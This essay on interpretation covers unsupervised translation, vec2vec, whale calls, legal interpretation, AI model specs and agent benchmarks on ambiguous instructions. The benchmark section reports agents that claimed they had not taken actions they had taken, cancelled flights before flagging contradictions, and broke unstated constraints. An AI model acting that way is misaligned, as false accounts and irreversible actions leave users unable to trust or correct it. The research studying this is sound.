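Ventris needed names that sounded alike in two languages. In principle, a translator needs no similarity of sound and can instead compare which words occur together. Suppose a language has three words, a, b and c. In a collection of its texts, a and b occur in the same sentence 5 times, a and c 3 times, and b and c twice. A second language has the words x, y and z, and its counts are 5 for x and y, 3 for x and z, and 2 for y and z.

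There are six ways to match the words, but only one preserves the counts. The two pairs that occur 5 times must match each other, so a and b correspond to x and y in some order. Similarly, a and c must correspond to x and z. Since a is in both pairs, it must match x, which is in both of the others. Then b must match y, and c must match z.

If the counts in both languages are instead 5, 5 and 2, a still has to match x, because each is the only word in its language that belongs to both frequent pairs. But b and c have the same pattern of use, so we can match them with y and z either way round. Collecting more sentences won't help if the pattern stays the same. A fourth word that often occurs with b and seldom with c might break the tie, whereas no extra word would break the tie in the permutation argument.

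A perfect match can also be wrong. Suppose x, y and z are the translations of a, b and c, but speakers of the two languages talk about different things. Speakers of the second language use x with z 5 times, x with y 3 times, and y with z twice. The only matching that preserves the counts now pairs b with z and c with y. So this method assumes both that the pattern has no ties and that people use corresponding words in corresponding ways.

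### Translation without parallel texts

In 2017 and 2018, several groups of researchers showed that computers could translate without parallel texts, which say the same thing in two languages. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, by Conneau, Lample and colleagues, is one of the best-known examples. A program gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, as LLMs do, and then looks for a way to match the vectors of one language to those of the other.

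In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) explain that researchers commonly look for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that maps one language's word vectors onto another's. A rotation moves all the points without changing the distances between them. If "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "ice" in the English vectors, the French words for them should form a similar triangle among the French vectors. With thousands of words instead of three, there may be only one rotation that fits well.

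Other researchers used related methods to translate whole sentences, for example between English and French. These cases are favourable because English and French speakers write about many of the same things. Earlier work on matching words also typically relied on some overlap between the vocabularies.

### Translating between models

Two language models can differ a little as two languages do. Encoders are models that turn a whole passage of text into a vector called an embedding, and different encoders can give the same passage completely different embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without being shown any passage in both.

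They trained each translator on two sets of a million short passages, taken from questions that people had asked and answers from Wikipedia. No passage was in both sets. Vec2vec converts embeddings from either encoder into a shared form and then into the other encoder's form. Its training combines several requirements:

- A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that it can't distinguish.
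- An embedding that vec2vec translates into the other form and back again should end up where it started.
- Passages whose embeddings were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.
- Converting an embedding into the shared form and straight back should also leave it unchanged.

The first requirement alone would not be enough, because vec2vec could meet it by turning the embedding of a passage about lunch into a realistic embedding of a passage about tax. When Jha and colleagues left out either the second or the third requirement, the translator they tested almost never found the right passage.

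Accuracy is how often the translated embedding was closer to the correct passage's embedding than to any other. In the first three rows of the table, the two encoders in each pair are built on different kinds of network. For these pairs, untranslated embeddings gave almost no correct matches on the Wikipedia material.

| Test | Passages to choose from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| New passages of the kind used in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
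| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| From text encoders to CLIP, which also learned from images | 8,192 | 0% to 35% |
| From CLIP to text encoders | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

Vec2vec also needs a lot of text. For one pair of encoders, its accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the first encoder, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

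The translations preserved some of what the passages were about. In a test on 50 emails from the energy company Enron, another program turned translated embeddings back into text. For some pairs of encoders, a language model classified the recovered text as revealing information from up to 80% of the emails. The program turned the embedding of an email about an expense report, for instance, into a sentence about an "upcoming expense statement".

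This is strong evidence that different models can arrange the same material in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could recover the meaning of a text. The encoders had all learned from text that people wrote, and Jha and colleagues assumed they knew the language of the hidden passages. They also had full use of one of the two encoders, which served the same purpose as Greek did for Ventris. The surviving Linear A texts contain only several thousand signs, so a method that fails with 10,000 passages is unlikely to be much use on them.

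### Translating whales

Goldwasser and colleagues studied whether sperm whale calls could be translated into English. Sperm whales live very different lives from people and, as far as we know, their calls have nothing like English grammar, so matching the overall structure of the two languages won't work. The researchers proposed judging which English translations are plausible, which a language model can do. GPT-3, for example, rated a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother as over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence about its father.

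A program would try many possible translators, each a complete rule for turning calls into English. It would use each one to translate all the recordings, score the plausibility of every translation, and choose the translator whose scores have the highest product. A wrong translator may produce a sensible translation by luck, but it should eventually produce nonsense as it translates more recordings.

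Three Welsh sentences and four English ones about which animals eat which illustrate the idea. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English ones say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (tiny crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so it matches "sharks". The only other animal that sharks eat in the English sentences is salmon, so "eog" is salmon, and "bennog", which salmon eat, is herring.

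Much depends on the sentence about sharks eating sharks. Without it in either language, the Welsh text contains only the statements that a siarc eats an eog and an eog eats a bennog. If we ignore the spelling, these could be about sharks, salmon and herring, or about salmon, herring and mysidacea, even if we know the word order. The two readings are tied in the same way as b and c.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit on how often the chosen translator will be wrong in a simplified model of this kind. With high probability, the error rate is at most a constant multiple of

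log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things the English sentences are about, r is the number the whales' sentences are about, and m is the number of whale sentences. The average number of connections per thing in the English sentences is d, so d is high if each animal eats many others. The agreement between the two sets of facts is α, which is 1 if they agree completely. More recordings shrink the second term towards zero but don't affect the first, so some translators could remain tied however many recordings there were. If α is halved, d has to be four times as large to keep the first term the same. A richer language has a higher d and is therefore easier to translate, because a wrong translator has more chances to produce nonsense.

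These results give some reason for optimism about translating whale communication, but they come from randomly generated facts, not from whales. The proof assumes that the correct translator is among those the program considers. It may also be unclear what a correct translation would be, since English has few words for what a whale senses by sonar. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that someone fluent in both languages might have to settle for "(something about echolocation)".

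### When concepts have to correspond

A whale and a person could both talk sensibly about the sea and still have concepts that don't match. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out for two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it differently. A latent variable is something an agent uses in its explanation but doesn't observe directly.

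Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it 1,000 times. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Which coin it is counts as a latent variable, and it has two useful properties:

- For anyone who knows which coin it is, the first 500 tosses provide no further information about the last 500.
- Anyone can work out which coin it is, almost for certain, from either half of the tosses alone.

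A latent variable with both properties is called natural. Suppose Priya and Luis each explain the tosses with their own natural latent. Luis can work out the value of his from either half of the tosses. Once the value of Priya's is known, the two halves are independent, so if the value of Luis's could still vary, the two halves would sometimes indicate different values. That can't happen, because both halves reveal the same value, so Priya's latent determines Luis's. By the same argument, Luis's determines Priya's, so each can translate the other's concept.

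With only two tosses, the second property is missing, because one toss isn't enough to identify the coin. Priya may think there are two coins, while Luis may think there is one fair coin whose second toss repeats the first 82% of the time. They make the same predictions, including a 41% chance of two heads, but Luis can't tell from the first toss which of Priya's coins it was.

Wentworth and Lorell show that their conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. This is encouraging for ordinary concepts. A herd of cattle can be recognised from many different observations, so two observers who predict its behaviour equally well may be likely to have corresponding concepts. The theorem can guarantee that a translation exists, but the agents still have to work out which words stand for which concepts.

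### When neither language is understood

A scholar who found a perfect match between Linear A and another undeciphered script would have a bilingual dictionary for two languages that nobody can read. She could read one as soon as someone learned the other, but until then she would not know which word meant "cattle". Vec2vec and the proposed method for whales avoid this problem because people already understand the language on one side.

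Readers can sometimes work out a word's meaning using something other than a related language. On several Linear A tablets, the word transcribed as "ku-ro" comes before the sum of the numbers above it, so scholars generally agree that it means "total". They didn't need a related language because they could check the addition. The octopus on the cable had nothing like this to help it work out what "coconut" meant.

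A reader can use a text's structure to work out what it refers to if they already know the relevant part of the world and the text has enough structure to identify it. Arithmetic is an unusually good case, because the numbers are on the tablet. A word for a god or a tax is much harder to identify this way, since many different words could fill the same place in a list.

### Messages for strangers in space

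People who write messages for extraterrestrials can choose which parts of the world to start from. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal began with arithmetic in *Lincos* (1960), a language that he hoped radio signals could teach to any intelligent listener. Each number is represented by that many pulses, which is convenient because three pulses are themselves an example of three things. If the same signal always comes between a longer run of pulses and a shorter one, it probably means "is greater than".

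Later lessons deal with time, behaviour and physics. In one exchange, a character asks for the number x such that 2x = 5, another answers 5/2, and the first approves. A listener might take the sign of approval to mean "true". Freudenthal guarded against this by including true answers that the questioner rejects, such as 10/4 when 5/2 is simpler. This rules out one misreading, but as with plus and quus, other interpretations will fit any finite number of lessons. The listener also has to recognise that these are conversations, and no run of pulses is an example of approval in the way that three pulses are an example of three.

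In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a 1,679-bit picture towards a star cluster. Since 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, a reader can arrange the bits in a rectangle in only two ways, and only one produces the picture. The picture includes the numbers from one to ten, a double helix of DNA and a human figure.

The number 14 beside the figure gives a person's height in wavelengths of the signal. The wavelength was about 12.6 centimetres, so the person is about 176 centimetres tall. The reader doesn't need to know what a centimetre is, because she can measure the wavelength of the signal she receives. But she has no comparable way to tell that the shape is meant to be a person or that the number is a height.

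The artist Daniela de Paulis tested such a message on people in her project *A Sign in Space*. On 24 May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it to radio telescopes on Earth, and anyone could try to decode it. Within a couple of weeks, volunteers had extracted an image of five clusters of white dots on a black background, but they couldn't agree on what it showed.

In June 2024 Ken and Keli Chaffin, an American father and daughter, found another step in decoding the image. They treated it as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid in which a simple rule repeatedly changes the cells. The dots moved until they formed diagrams of five amino acids, which living things use to build proteins. People who know some chemistry can at least agree on what the diagrams show.

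They still haven't agreed on what the message means. The sender might be describing its own body, asking whether ours is similar, or offering a recipe. All of these fit the same five diagrams, so decoding the image further won't necessarily help. De Paulis can say what she and her colleagues had in mind. If a real stranger had sent the diagrams, people could send some back and see what came next, as the players in the colour game did, but a reply might take thousands of years.

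## What an ambiguous instruction asks an AI system to do

An AI system can often get a reply from the manager in minutes, while one from a distant star might take thousands of years. The system also knows English well and can open the folder. But before it can decide whether to ask her anything, it needs to know what would count as carrying out her instruction correctly.

The standard could be the public meaning of the words, which is what the sentence means in English in the situation where she used it. Another is her intention, in which case the system gets the instruction right only if it does what she had in mind. A third is what a reasonable hearer with the same evidence would take her to intend. These standards agree when people choose their words well, so to tell them apart we need cases in which somebody makes a mistake.

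### The doctor and the nurse

Stone and Stojnić describe Dr X, who wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6 p.m. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and Dr X forgot to wind his watch, which stopped at 4 p.m. It is now 5 p.m., so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7 p.m.

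On another occasion, Dr X texts the nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a reminder he meant to send to his child. The nurse carries out a test on a patient.

Stone and Stojnić think the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions both times. She misunderstood what Dr X meant, but not what his words meant. If words had no meaning without a matching intention, Dr X would have given her no instruction, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that either he or the nurse would accept that.

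The table applies each standard to these cases and to the manager who had reading A in mind but wrote just after complaining about the drafts.

| Standard | Room 9 | The text message | The manager's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public meaning | Jane, at 7 p.m. | the patient's test, at 4 p.m. | A or B |
| Intention | Mary, at 6 p.m. | nothing for the nurse to do | A |
| Reasonable hearer | depends on what the nurse knows | depends on what the nurse knows | B |

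If the nurse has never met either patient and can't see the watch, she has every reason to go to Jane at seven. But if she has just read on the charts that Mary is due for medication at six and Jane isn't taking any, she should realise that Dr X has made a mistake. And if no patient has a test at four, she should suspect that the message wasn't for her.

The text message also raises a doubt about how independent public meaning is. The English words "the test" don't pick out a patient's test, and Dr X was thinking about a school. The words are connected with the patient only because a nurse received them at work. So in this case we seem to work out the public meaning by asking what the nurse could reasonably conclude.

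The nurse's defence is a good answer to anyone who blames her, but it doesn't show that Jane should have had the medication. If the nurse had learned about the swap in time, she should have gone to Mary. This suggests that someone trying to help should aim to do what the speaker intended, and that we should judge her by what a reasonable hearer would have done with her evidence. That evidence includes more than the words, though they are a large part of it.

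### Statutes and contracts

Judges have more reason than nurses to keep to the words. The many members of a legislature may have voted for a law for different reasons, and citizens have to obey it without knowing what those reasons were. Textualists therefore interpret a statute by what its words would ordinarily convey to a reasonable reader. Purposivists interpret the words in light of what the law was for.

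*Church of the Holy Trinity v United States* (1892) is a well-known purposive decision. Congress had made it illegal to bring foreigners into the country under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired an English rector. The Supreme Court accepted that the hiring fell within the letter of the law but ruled that the law didn't apply, because Congress had been concerned about cheap manual labour. Textualists object that the law's list of exceptions included actors and singers but not ministers.

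Textualism differs from taking words literally. In *Smith v United States* (1993), a man had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the Supreme Court held that he had used a firearm in a drug crime. Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist judge, disagreed. He pointed out that if we ask someone whether he uses a cane, we want to know whether he walks with one, not whether he displays his grandfather's in the hall.

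Contract law relies more on the reasonable hearer. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer after seeing a sample. He thought the oats were old, but they were new. The judges held that his private belief would not release him from the contract. A person is bound by terms if his behaviour would make a reasonable person think he was agreeing to them. The result would have been different if the farmer had known that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

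Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. It protects each side from the other's claims about secret intentions, which matters when a buyer or seller wants to escape a bad bargain. The manager and her assistant are not bargaining, and neither gains if he follows words she didn't mean. The main reason for an objective standard is therefore much weaker between them, at least until something goes wrong and they have to decide who was at fault.

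### Two ships called Peerless

Sometimes none of the standards produces an answer. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a seller agreed to supply cotton arriving in Liverpool from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers refused the cotton when it came on the December ship, saying they had meant the October one.

The name "Peerless" applied to both ships, so its public meaning didn't settle which one the contract referred to. The parties meant different ships, and a reasonable person in either position could have thought of either one. The court ruled for the buyers without giving its reasons. Later lawyers have usually explained the ruling by saying that the parties had no shared meaning and therefore no contract.

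The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a different explanation in *The Common Law* (1881). He thought the problem was that the parties had said different things, not that they had meant different things, because each had used a name for a different ship. This resembles Kaplan's view that a speaker's intention determines which of two identically spelled words she has used. The argument is surprising from Holmes, who generally thought that contracts depend on what people say and do rather than on what they have in mind.

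American contract law now has a more detailed rule for such cases. If one party knew what the second meant, and the second didn't know of any different meaning, the contract has the second party's meaning. Without this rule, a seller who knew about both ships could keep quiet and later choose whichever suited him.

A similar rule makes sense for an assistant. People often don't notice when their own sentences are ambiguous, because they already know what they mean. If an AI system has noticed both readings and the manager hasn't, only the system can prevent the misunderstanding. If it then deletes the wrong thing, it shouldn't be able to defend itself by saying that the instruction could be read that way.

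A court that finds no contract can leave the cotton where it is. An AI assistant can also do nothing, but the manager may need the folder cleared, so the assistant has to weigh the harm from a delay against the harm from a mistake.

### How developers tell models to read instructions

AI companies have started to publish rules for handling ambiguous instructions. A 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. It says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025).

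OpenAI published an updated version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI distinguishes this faithfulness to intent from literal obedience and admits its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

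Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which only follows instructions literally fails in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their control. According to Mowshowitz, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, try to cover the different possibilities when a question is ambiguous, and ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed.

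In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he does. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that if he orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model shouldn't ask. Although cupcakes are sweets, the instruction was about impulses. The same kind of reasoning exempted the English rector. Mowshowitz would let users make such instructions harder to cancel with a later request.

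The exact wording of an instruction matters more once someone has set limits. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the model should propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It may not then exceed those limits, even if doing so would benefit the user. This seems sensible, because the user can't predict what the model will do if it can break a limit whenever it thinks it has a good reason.

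In another of Clubic's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay. Most people who say "by any means" don't mean to include lies like this one. But OpenAI also requires its models to be honest, so the answer would presumably be the same if the user did mean to include them. The example therefore doesn't show how a model should interpret "by any means" when honesty isn't at stake. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about many of the new examples. He thinks they have several reasons supporting the same answer, and so give little guidance in hard cases.

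A reasonable interpretation of an instruction also depends on how much the system knows about the user. Suppose someone asks for a chicken pad Thai, and the model can see an old email in which he told a restaurant about his severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask his permission before adding a note to the order. A stranger taking the order would have no reason to raise the subject, so the same words can call for different behaviour from a system that knows more about him.

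Instead of silently guessing or stopping to ask, a model can sometimes act on an assumption and state it. Infobae describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously said that she likes predictable hours. The model can use this preference if it states the assumption so that she can correct it. This works well for a comparison because she can read it before acting on it. It would be little help to the manager to learn of the assumption after the system had permanently deleted the files.

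The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, based on its text, its explanations and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, although Davidson's interpreter had no such explanations.

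### Interpreting the rules themselves

OpenAI tells its models to apply the same approach to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Model Spec. But the Model Spec is more like a statute than like the manager's message, because it applies to a vast number of conversations and a model can't stop in the middle of one to ask OpenAI what a sentence was for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to "the letter and spirit" of those with higher authority, but it must first interpret the instructions to know whether they conflict.

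*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models from several companies on about 300,000 scenarios and scored how far each response favoured or opposed particular values. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The paper linked high disagreement to problems in the Model Spec of the time. The totals alone don't show that its wording was unclear, since companies train their models to follow different principles.

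Legal methods may reduce this kind of disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two of them. The first is to revise rules that interpreters understand differently, much as a legislature amends a law. The second is to give interpreters instructions on how to read the rules, like the canons that judges use, such as the canon that a word in a list takes its sense from the words around it. In a test on 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations with chatbots, both methods made a panel's judgements more consistent. Consistency makes a system easier to predict, but interpreters can also agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule would reject.

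### When to ask

The manager can answer a question but would rather not have to. The system should decide whether to ask her based on how likely each reading is and how bad a mistake would be. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that before she wrote, her past habits suggested a 70% chance that she would want A and a 30% chance that she would want B. Someone who wants A has a good reason to choose a clearer wording, such as "the old reports that have drafts", so suppose also that she would use her actual wording 20% of the time if she wanted A and 60% of the time if she wanted B. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the two figures for each reading and divide each product by their sum, 0.32.

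| Reading | Probability before the message | Chance of this wording | Product | Probability after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

B is now slightly more likely than A. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 20 and a question as a loss of 1, acting on B has an expected loss of 0.4375 × 20 = 8.75, and acting on A has an expected loss of 11.25, so the system should ask. If it can undo the deletion, and a mistake counts as a loss of only 2, acting on B has an expected loss of 0.875. This is less than the loss from asking, so the system should go ahead.

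If a wrong guess is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the system would have to be at least 95% sure of a reading before acting without asking. If a wrong guess is only twice as bad, the system would never need to ask which of two readings is meant, because one of them is always at least 50% likely.

The most probable interpretation isn't always the best one to act on, because one mistake can do more harm than the other. So far the example has treated both mistakes as equally harmful, which isn't realistic. With a one-year cut-off, A deletes only the first report, while B also deletes the second report and both drafts. If the system wrongly acts on A, the manager can delete the other three files later. Suppose this mistake does 2 units of harm, while wrongly acting on B still does 20. The expected harm is then 0.5625 × 2 = 1.125 for A, compared with 8.75 for B. If she is on a plane and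 waiting for her answer would do 3 units of harm, the system should act on A, even though she more likely meant B.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of asking a question before acting:

V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant does, and U(y) is how good that outcome is for the user. The first part is the result the assistant can expect if it asks and then does what seems best, and the second is the result it can expect if it acts immediately. When either wrong deletion means a loss of 20, a clear and truthful answer from the manager is worth 8.75. If she replies in a hurry and gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the expected loss after asking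 is 2, so the question is worth 6.75, which is still much more than the burden of asking.

An AI system can also use the formula to choose between questions. If a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably more useful than asking about the food. In the manager's folder, the cut-off matters because one report is two months old. If every report were three years old, asking about the cut-off would be useless, since the system would delete the same reports whatever the answer.

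None of this explains how words get their meanings. The figures of 20% and 60% are estimates of how an English speaker would express each wish, and nobody could make them without knowing English. Quine's linguist couldn't use the method to choose between rabbits and rabbit parts. Speakers would say "Gavagai" equally often on either translation, so the evidence wouldn't change her probabilities.

### Someone who has not decided

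In the formula, each outcome already has a value to the user before the question is asked. Pranav M R and colleagues build the same assumption into their training. They take a detailed description of a picture, hide some of the details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A language model with the full description plays the user and answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of the hidden details it has recovered. Recovering three out of four equally important details gives a reward of 0.75.

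In 456 later sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match reference images more closely and with fewer questions than before training. This is encouraging for users who know what they want. But the participants had an image to match, just as the simulated users had a complete description, so there was always a correct answer for the assistant to find.

The manager who copied her instruction from a checklist has no such answer, because she hasn't thought about whether the drafts should go. The system can still estimate a 56% chance that she would choose B if asked, and use that figure in the same calculation. But the figure is now a prediction about a choice she hasn't made, rather than an estimate of what she already has in mind. If the system acts on B and she later says she is happy with the result, it has made a decision that suits her but hasn't discovered what she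 meant.

Mowshowitz quotes a similar distinction from OpenAI. If a user is about to send an angry email that he would regret on reflection, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". That user has a definite intention, at least for now. The manager with the checklist has none to override, so a system can more easily put its own preference in place of hers without either of them noticing.

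The system still doesn't have to ask about everything she has left open. People delegate work partly to avoid making small decisions, and she may not care in what order the system deletes the files, in which case no order goes against her wishes. The case for asking is stronger when she would care once she noticed what was at stake, as she probably would if the folder held the only copies of the drafts.

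It also affects how the system should ask. If she already has A in mind, a leading question such as "Shall I delete the drafts too?" may annoy her, but she can say no. If she hasn't decided, it may prompt a yes that a neutral question wouldn't have. "Which did you mean?" is also a poor question then, because it invites her to report an intention she never had. It would be better to tell her which files each option would delete and ask what she wants. That works whether or not she has decided, which the system often can't tell. If she hadn't decided and now chooses B, her answer gives the instruction a definite meaning it lacked when she sent it.

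## How AI systems handle ambiguous instructions in tests

An AI system can weigh the trouble of asking a question against the harm of a mistake only if it notices that an instruction is ambiguous. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether AI agents notice ambiguity. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by opening, editing and sending files.

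### One task, seven sets of instructions

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) has seven versions of the instructions for each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder. One version contains everything the agent needs. In each of the other six, one kind of information is ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do.

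In the full version of one task, the AI system must report the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must produce a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to produce. For a sales report, the full version identifies the authoritative source, the ambiguous version mentions only the available sources, and the third gives no guidance about sources. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the altered versions, and the researchers reviewed them.

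The study tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with information and runs the tools it chooses. With three attempts at every version, there were 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the rules in the full version, even if its own instructions didn't mention them.

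| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Leaving information out did more harm than making it ambiguous, and the effect depended on the kind of information. Agents that didn't know the goal usually failed to finish. Agents given unclear context processed the most text, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources. Agents given unclear constraints finished about as often as usual but broke the rules.

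The 0% in the last row doesn't mean that the agents disobeyed instructions. In a scheduling task, for instance, this version drops the ban on opening certain material but leaves the agent with tools that can open it, so an agent that used them broke a rule it was never given. The result is better evidence that agents don't guess unstated rules than that they misunderstand instructions. It supports the researchers' advice that users state what is off limits before anything else.

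Performance with full instructions was a poor predictor of performance with unclear or incomplete ones. The two GPT models did best with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth out of five when something was unclear or missing.

### What a reply might have saved

Agents that asked for clarification in these tests never got an answer. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the version with full instructions. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times without knowing the goal. It asks a question in four attempts, all of which fail, and succeeds in one of the other six. If it succeeds 75% of the time with full instructions, the four attempts count as three successes, and its estimated success rate rises from 10% to 40%.

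By this method, clarification would have raised success by an average of 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear. The gain was 24.1 points when the goal was missing and 6.6 when it was ambiguous. It was about 8 points for unclear context and 3 for unclear constraints, which agents seldom asked about. The estimate assumes that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start, so a manager's hurried reply might help less. The estimate also covers only the questions these agents asked, and agents that asked better questions might gain more.

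How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear or missing information in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The standard deviation of the average rates was 7.4 points across harnesses and 3.9 across models, but this difference is mainly due to NullClaw, since the other three harnesses were within about two points of each other. No single harness suited every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

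### Knowing when not to act

An agent that asked about everything would also be a poor assistant. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents can tell when to act and when to refuse or ask. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single respect that makes acting a mistake. For example, one instruction requires the agent to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version, but a registry lists the approved version as 2025.

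An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. One that ignored the instructions and acted at random with probability *p* would get both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The average score across 17 models was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. One of the eight categories covers ambiguous actions. If the manager wrote "Finalise the report", for instance, she might want her assistant to correct it, lock it against further changes or send it to a client. Scores in this category ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted them once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. A clearer pattern is that, on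 ambiguous actions, the models were 37 percentage points more accurate when they should act than when they should hold back.

The agents were no more likely to hold back correctly when a task involved a change, such as deleting a file, than when it only asked for information. Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, agents took the action and then told the user that they had not.

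The test gives a refusal the same credit as a question. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent damage, but a question would be much more useful to a manager who wants her report finalised.

### Asking, assuming or failing to notice

Agents that write research reports can go wrong without visible damage. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three of them: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. They began with the conversation logs of three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks and often reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first, such as a time period, a technical term or the desired format of the answer.

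They then removed these kinds of information from questions in existing tests. In one question, for example, they replaced the technical names of two classes of anti-inflammatory drug with "pain relievers". They scored every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the original question.

Removing one important detail often made the answers significantly worse, especially when the detail was a technical term or a limit on the question's scope. But the sources that the agents cited supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the references might not realise that the report answered a different question from hers. The agents' searches also used fewer words from the user's question and more that came from neither the question nor anything they had found, which suggests that the agents were filling the gaps from their training.

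The agents either asked about an incomplete question, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing that it was incomplete. The last response was the most common for all three agents. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

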